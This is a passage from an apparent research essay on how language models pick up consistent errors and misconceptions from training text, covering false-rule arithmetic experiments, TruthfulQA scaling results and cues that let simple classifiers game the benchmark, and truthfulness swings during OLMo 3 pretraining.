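One consistent error was an exception. The models favoured the correct solution over it, even though it followed a single rule. A model therefore does not always keep an error just because the error is simple and regular.

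### The compression explanation

In the earlier version, Krestnikov used compression to explain the difference between random errors and false rules. Learning to predict a text well amounts to finding a short description of it. A true rule and an equally simple false rule take about the same space to describe, but a model would have to memorise each random error separately. On this view, training favours consistency, so it favours truth over errors only when the errors are inconsistent.

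One experiment seemed to support this. Krestnikov varied the number of false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each wrong solution. The model favored the correct solution in 46.6 percent of pairs when there was one false rule, 77.6 percent when there were two and 88.3 percent when there were ten.

Imitation alone would produce a similar rise. With two equally common false rules, a perfect imitator gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.25, so the correct solution is more probable in every pair. The only result left for compression to explain is why the real models did worse than this.

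In the revised paper, two experiments designed to identify compression raised the pairwise scores, but the share stayed flat or fell. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the work, not as a mechanism it measured. The early evidence that even the smallest model preferred correct solutions is no longer convincing either, because that preference does not appear in the share.

The earlier version also tested whether comparing a false rule's predictions with actual counts would help a model reject the rule. Some texts reported that the rule predicted 40 items but that someone had counted 50. These reports made little difference, perhaps because the gap was also regular. Under the false multiplication rule, the prediction is always short by exactly *a*, which a model can learn too.

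Checks within the mathematics, such as undoing a calculation or putting a solution back into its equation, seemed to work better. In the smallest model, the correct solution won 71 percent of pairs with such a check and 44 percent without it, but at 86 million parameters it won only 61 percent with the check. These are also pairwise scores, which the revised paper shows can rise without any growth in the correct solution's share.

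### When most of the text is false

Krestnikov also varied how much of the text was correct. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which models with 3.5 million parameters ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Correct part of the text | Against random errors | Against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 47% |
| 40% | 79% | 28% |
| 30% | 75% | 15% |
| 20% | 69% | 10% |

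When 60 percent of the text followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72 percent of the pairs. When 80 percent did, it preferred the false answer in 90 percent. The pairwise test is fair in this column because each problem has only one wrong solution. A model that imitated the text perfectly would prefer the false answer in every pair once that answer made up more than half of the text.

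In the column for random errors, the correct solution won 67 percent of pairs even in texts that were only 10 percent correct. If the other 90 percent is spread evenly over more than nine wrong solutions, each of them is rarer than the correct one, so this result does not necessarily show a strong attraction to truth.

Apart from the texts without errors, the mixtures ranged from half correct to one tenth correct, so Krestnikov did not test a mostly correct mixture. If the models treat true and false rules alike, we would expect roughly symmetrical results for consistent errors, with the correct answer winning about 90 percent of pairs when it made up 80 percent of the text.

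The mostly false mixtures are still relevant to mostly correct text. In the invented corpus of 1,000 passages, 80 percent of the passages on deceptive problems gave the same wrong answer. A model that learns each kind of problem separately should therefore answer the deceptive ones much as in the bottom row of the table. It is not known whether the 950 passages on ordinary problems would make the model more likely to answer the deceptive ones correctly.

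In an experiment in the earlier version, Krestnikov started with text that was half correct and half based on false rules, then added correct problems that connected derivatives with other calculations, such as finding tangent lines. When the added problems made up a quarter of the text, the models favored the correct derivative in 56 percent of pairs, up from 35 percent. When they made up half, the figure fell to 45 percent, although about three quarters of all the text was now correct. This shows that a large majority of correct text on related problems doesn't guarantee that a model will reject a false rule, but the models had only 3.5 million parameters and the effect was irregular, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

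### How the false rules differ from fallacies

Like human fallacies, the invented rules produce the same wrong answer each time, but their origins differ. Replacing a × b with a × (b − 1) gives a wrong answer to every multiplication unless a is zero, so a model could not learn this rule from correct arithmetic. Human fallacies, according to Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, come from a process that usually gives right answers.

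Krestnikov's experiments show that a model can copy a consistent error that appears often enough in its training text. They don't test whether a model could learn an error from correct judgments when the error itself is missing from the text. The high scores after training without false rules don't count against the shared-process explanation, because the correct solutions contained no hint of the false rules.

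A better imitation of a fallacy would be the mistake, made by some students, of always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. This method correctly gives 58 − 23 = 35 and fails only when the subtraction requires borrowing, as in 182 − 125. Someone could train a model on correct subtractions that never need borrowing, then test it on some that do. Adding a few borrowing examples, correct or incorrect, to the training data would produce the mostly correct mixtures that Krestnikov's experiments lack.

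Unlike the problems in Krestnikov's mathematics texts, ordinary writing also contains clues about whether a correct or a wrong answer will follow. A probability textbook and an anonymous comment on a website differ in style, and a model can learn to predict different answers in each. Its answer to the Linda problem therefore depends partly on which kind of writing the question resembles.

### Common misconceptions in real text

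TruthfulQA, the 2021 test of popular misconceptions, is the closest counterpart in natural text. It tests false beliefs rather than faulty inferences, but many writers share these errors too. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that they expected some people to answer falsely. The most truthful model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, avoided false statements on 58 percent of the questions. The human figure of 94 percent came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions and could look things up online.

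The table shows that, with an ordinary prompt, larger GPT-3 models were less truthful. An answer such as "no comment" counts as true but not informative.

| GPT-3 parameters | True | True and informative | False and informative (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37% | 14% | about 59% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 19% | 67% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 19% | about 76% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 18% | about 79% |

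The last two columns help explain this trend. Larger models gave fewer vague or irrelevant answers, and most of the answers that replaced them were definite and false. The number of answers that were both true and informative did not fall. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was mainly that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. GPT-3's errors on trick arithmetic had also become more human-like with size.

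The way the team chose its questions could have exaggerated the trend. They tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which makes that model look worse. They then wrote another 380 without this filter. On those, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, still fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.284 for the largest, although the second largest scored lowest, at 0.258. The trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that the team had not used for filtering, where truthfulness fell from 44 percent for the smallest model to 27 percent for the largest.

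To test whether the style of the questions caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to make it an ordinary question about trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these, so they were not worse at questions of this style in general. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Both results suggest the models learned the misconceptions from text, although the team couldn't rule out other weaknesses related to the questions' meaning.

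### What later models score

The trend reversed within about a year, when other developers tested models that they had fine-tuned on human preferences, connected to a web browser or trained on more carefully selected text. These models did better, and the largest versions outperformed smaller ones, but size alone still helped very little. By a simple extrapolation, InstructGPT, a fine-tuned GPT-3, would have scored only 48 percent on the multiple-choice questions even with 10²⁰ parameters, hundreds of millions of times as many as it had.

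Later multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the original version without seeing the questions, because the false options differed from the true ones in recognizable ways. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with only two options per question. It also reported that the highest scorers were by then often the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

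Even the two-option version contains clues to the correct answer. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical model that tells true answers from false ones without seeing the question, using six features such as the number of words and whether the answer begins with a negation. A high score may therefore overstate how many misconceptions a model has lost. Scoring freely written answers avoids this problem. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that a language model acting as judge agreed with human ratings more closely than multiple-choice scores did. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on the answers.

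With these reservations, the improvement shows that a finished model doesn't have to repeat every common error in its training text. It doesn't show that pretraining on more human text removes such errors, because most of the models that improved had also been fine-tuned or had other help. Testing that requires models without fine-tuning.

### Misconceptions during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of OLMo 3 saved at many points during pretraining. They first showed each version obviously true or false claims with correct labels, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they asked about claims whose truth is easy to misjudge, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that has learned to label claims by how true they sound will do badly on this test.

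Performance did not improve steadily with more training. The model repeatedly switched between tracking what was true and what sounded true, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. This also happened on new versions of the bat-and-ball problem and the other classic reflection problems. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 mostly kept giving the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball and lily-pad problems, while the 32-billion-parameter version switched between wrong and right answers, even late in pretraining.

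These changes can be very large. In another test, the answers to the sample sums happened to be 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence with 4. The larger model was right 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and about 82 percent after 2.21 trillion.

The developers shuffled the training text randomly, so the proportion of misconceptions in it should have stayed about the same throughout. That proportion alone can't explain why a model gives the common wrong answer at one point in training and the right one soon afterwards. Wen and colleagues suggest that simple patterns learned early compete with more general methods for the model's limited capacity, and that small differences in recent text may decide which prevails. Averaging five saved versions reduced the swings but didn't remove them.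 A researcher who tests only one saved version of a pretrained model may therefore find a fallacy that was absent shortly before, or miss one that is about to return.
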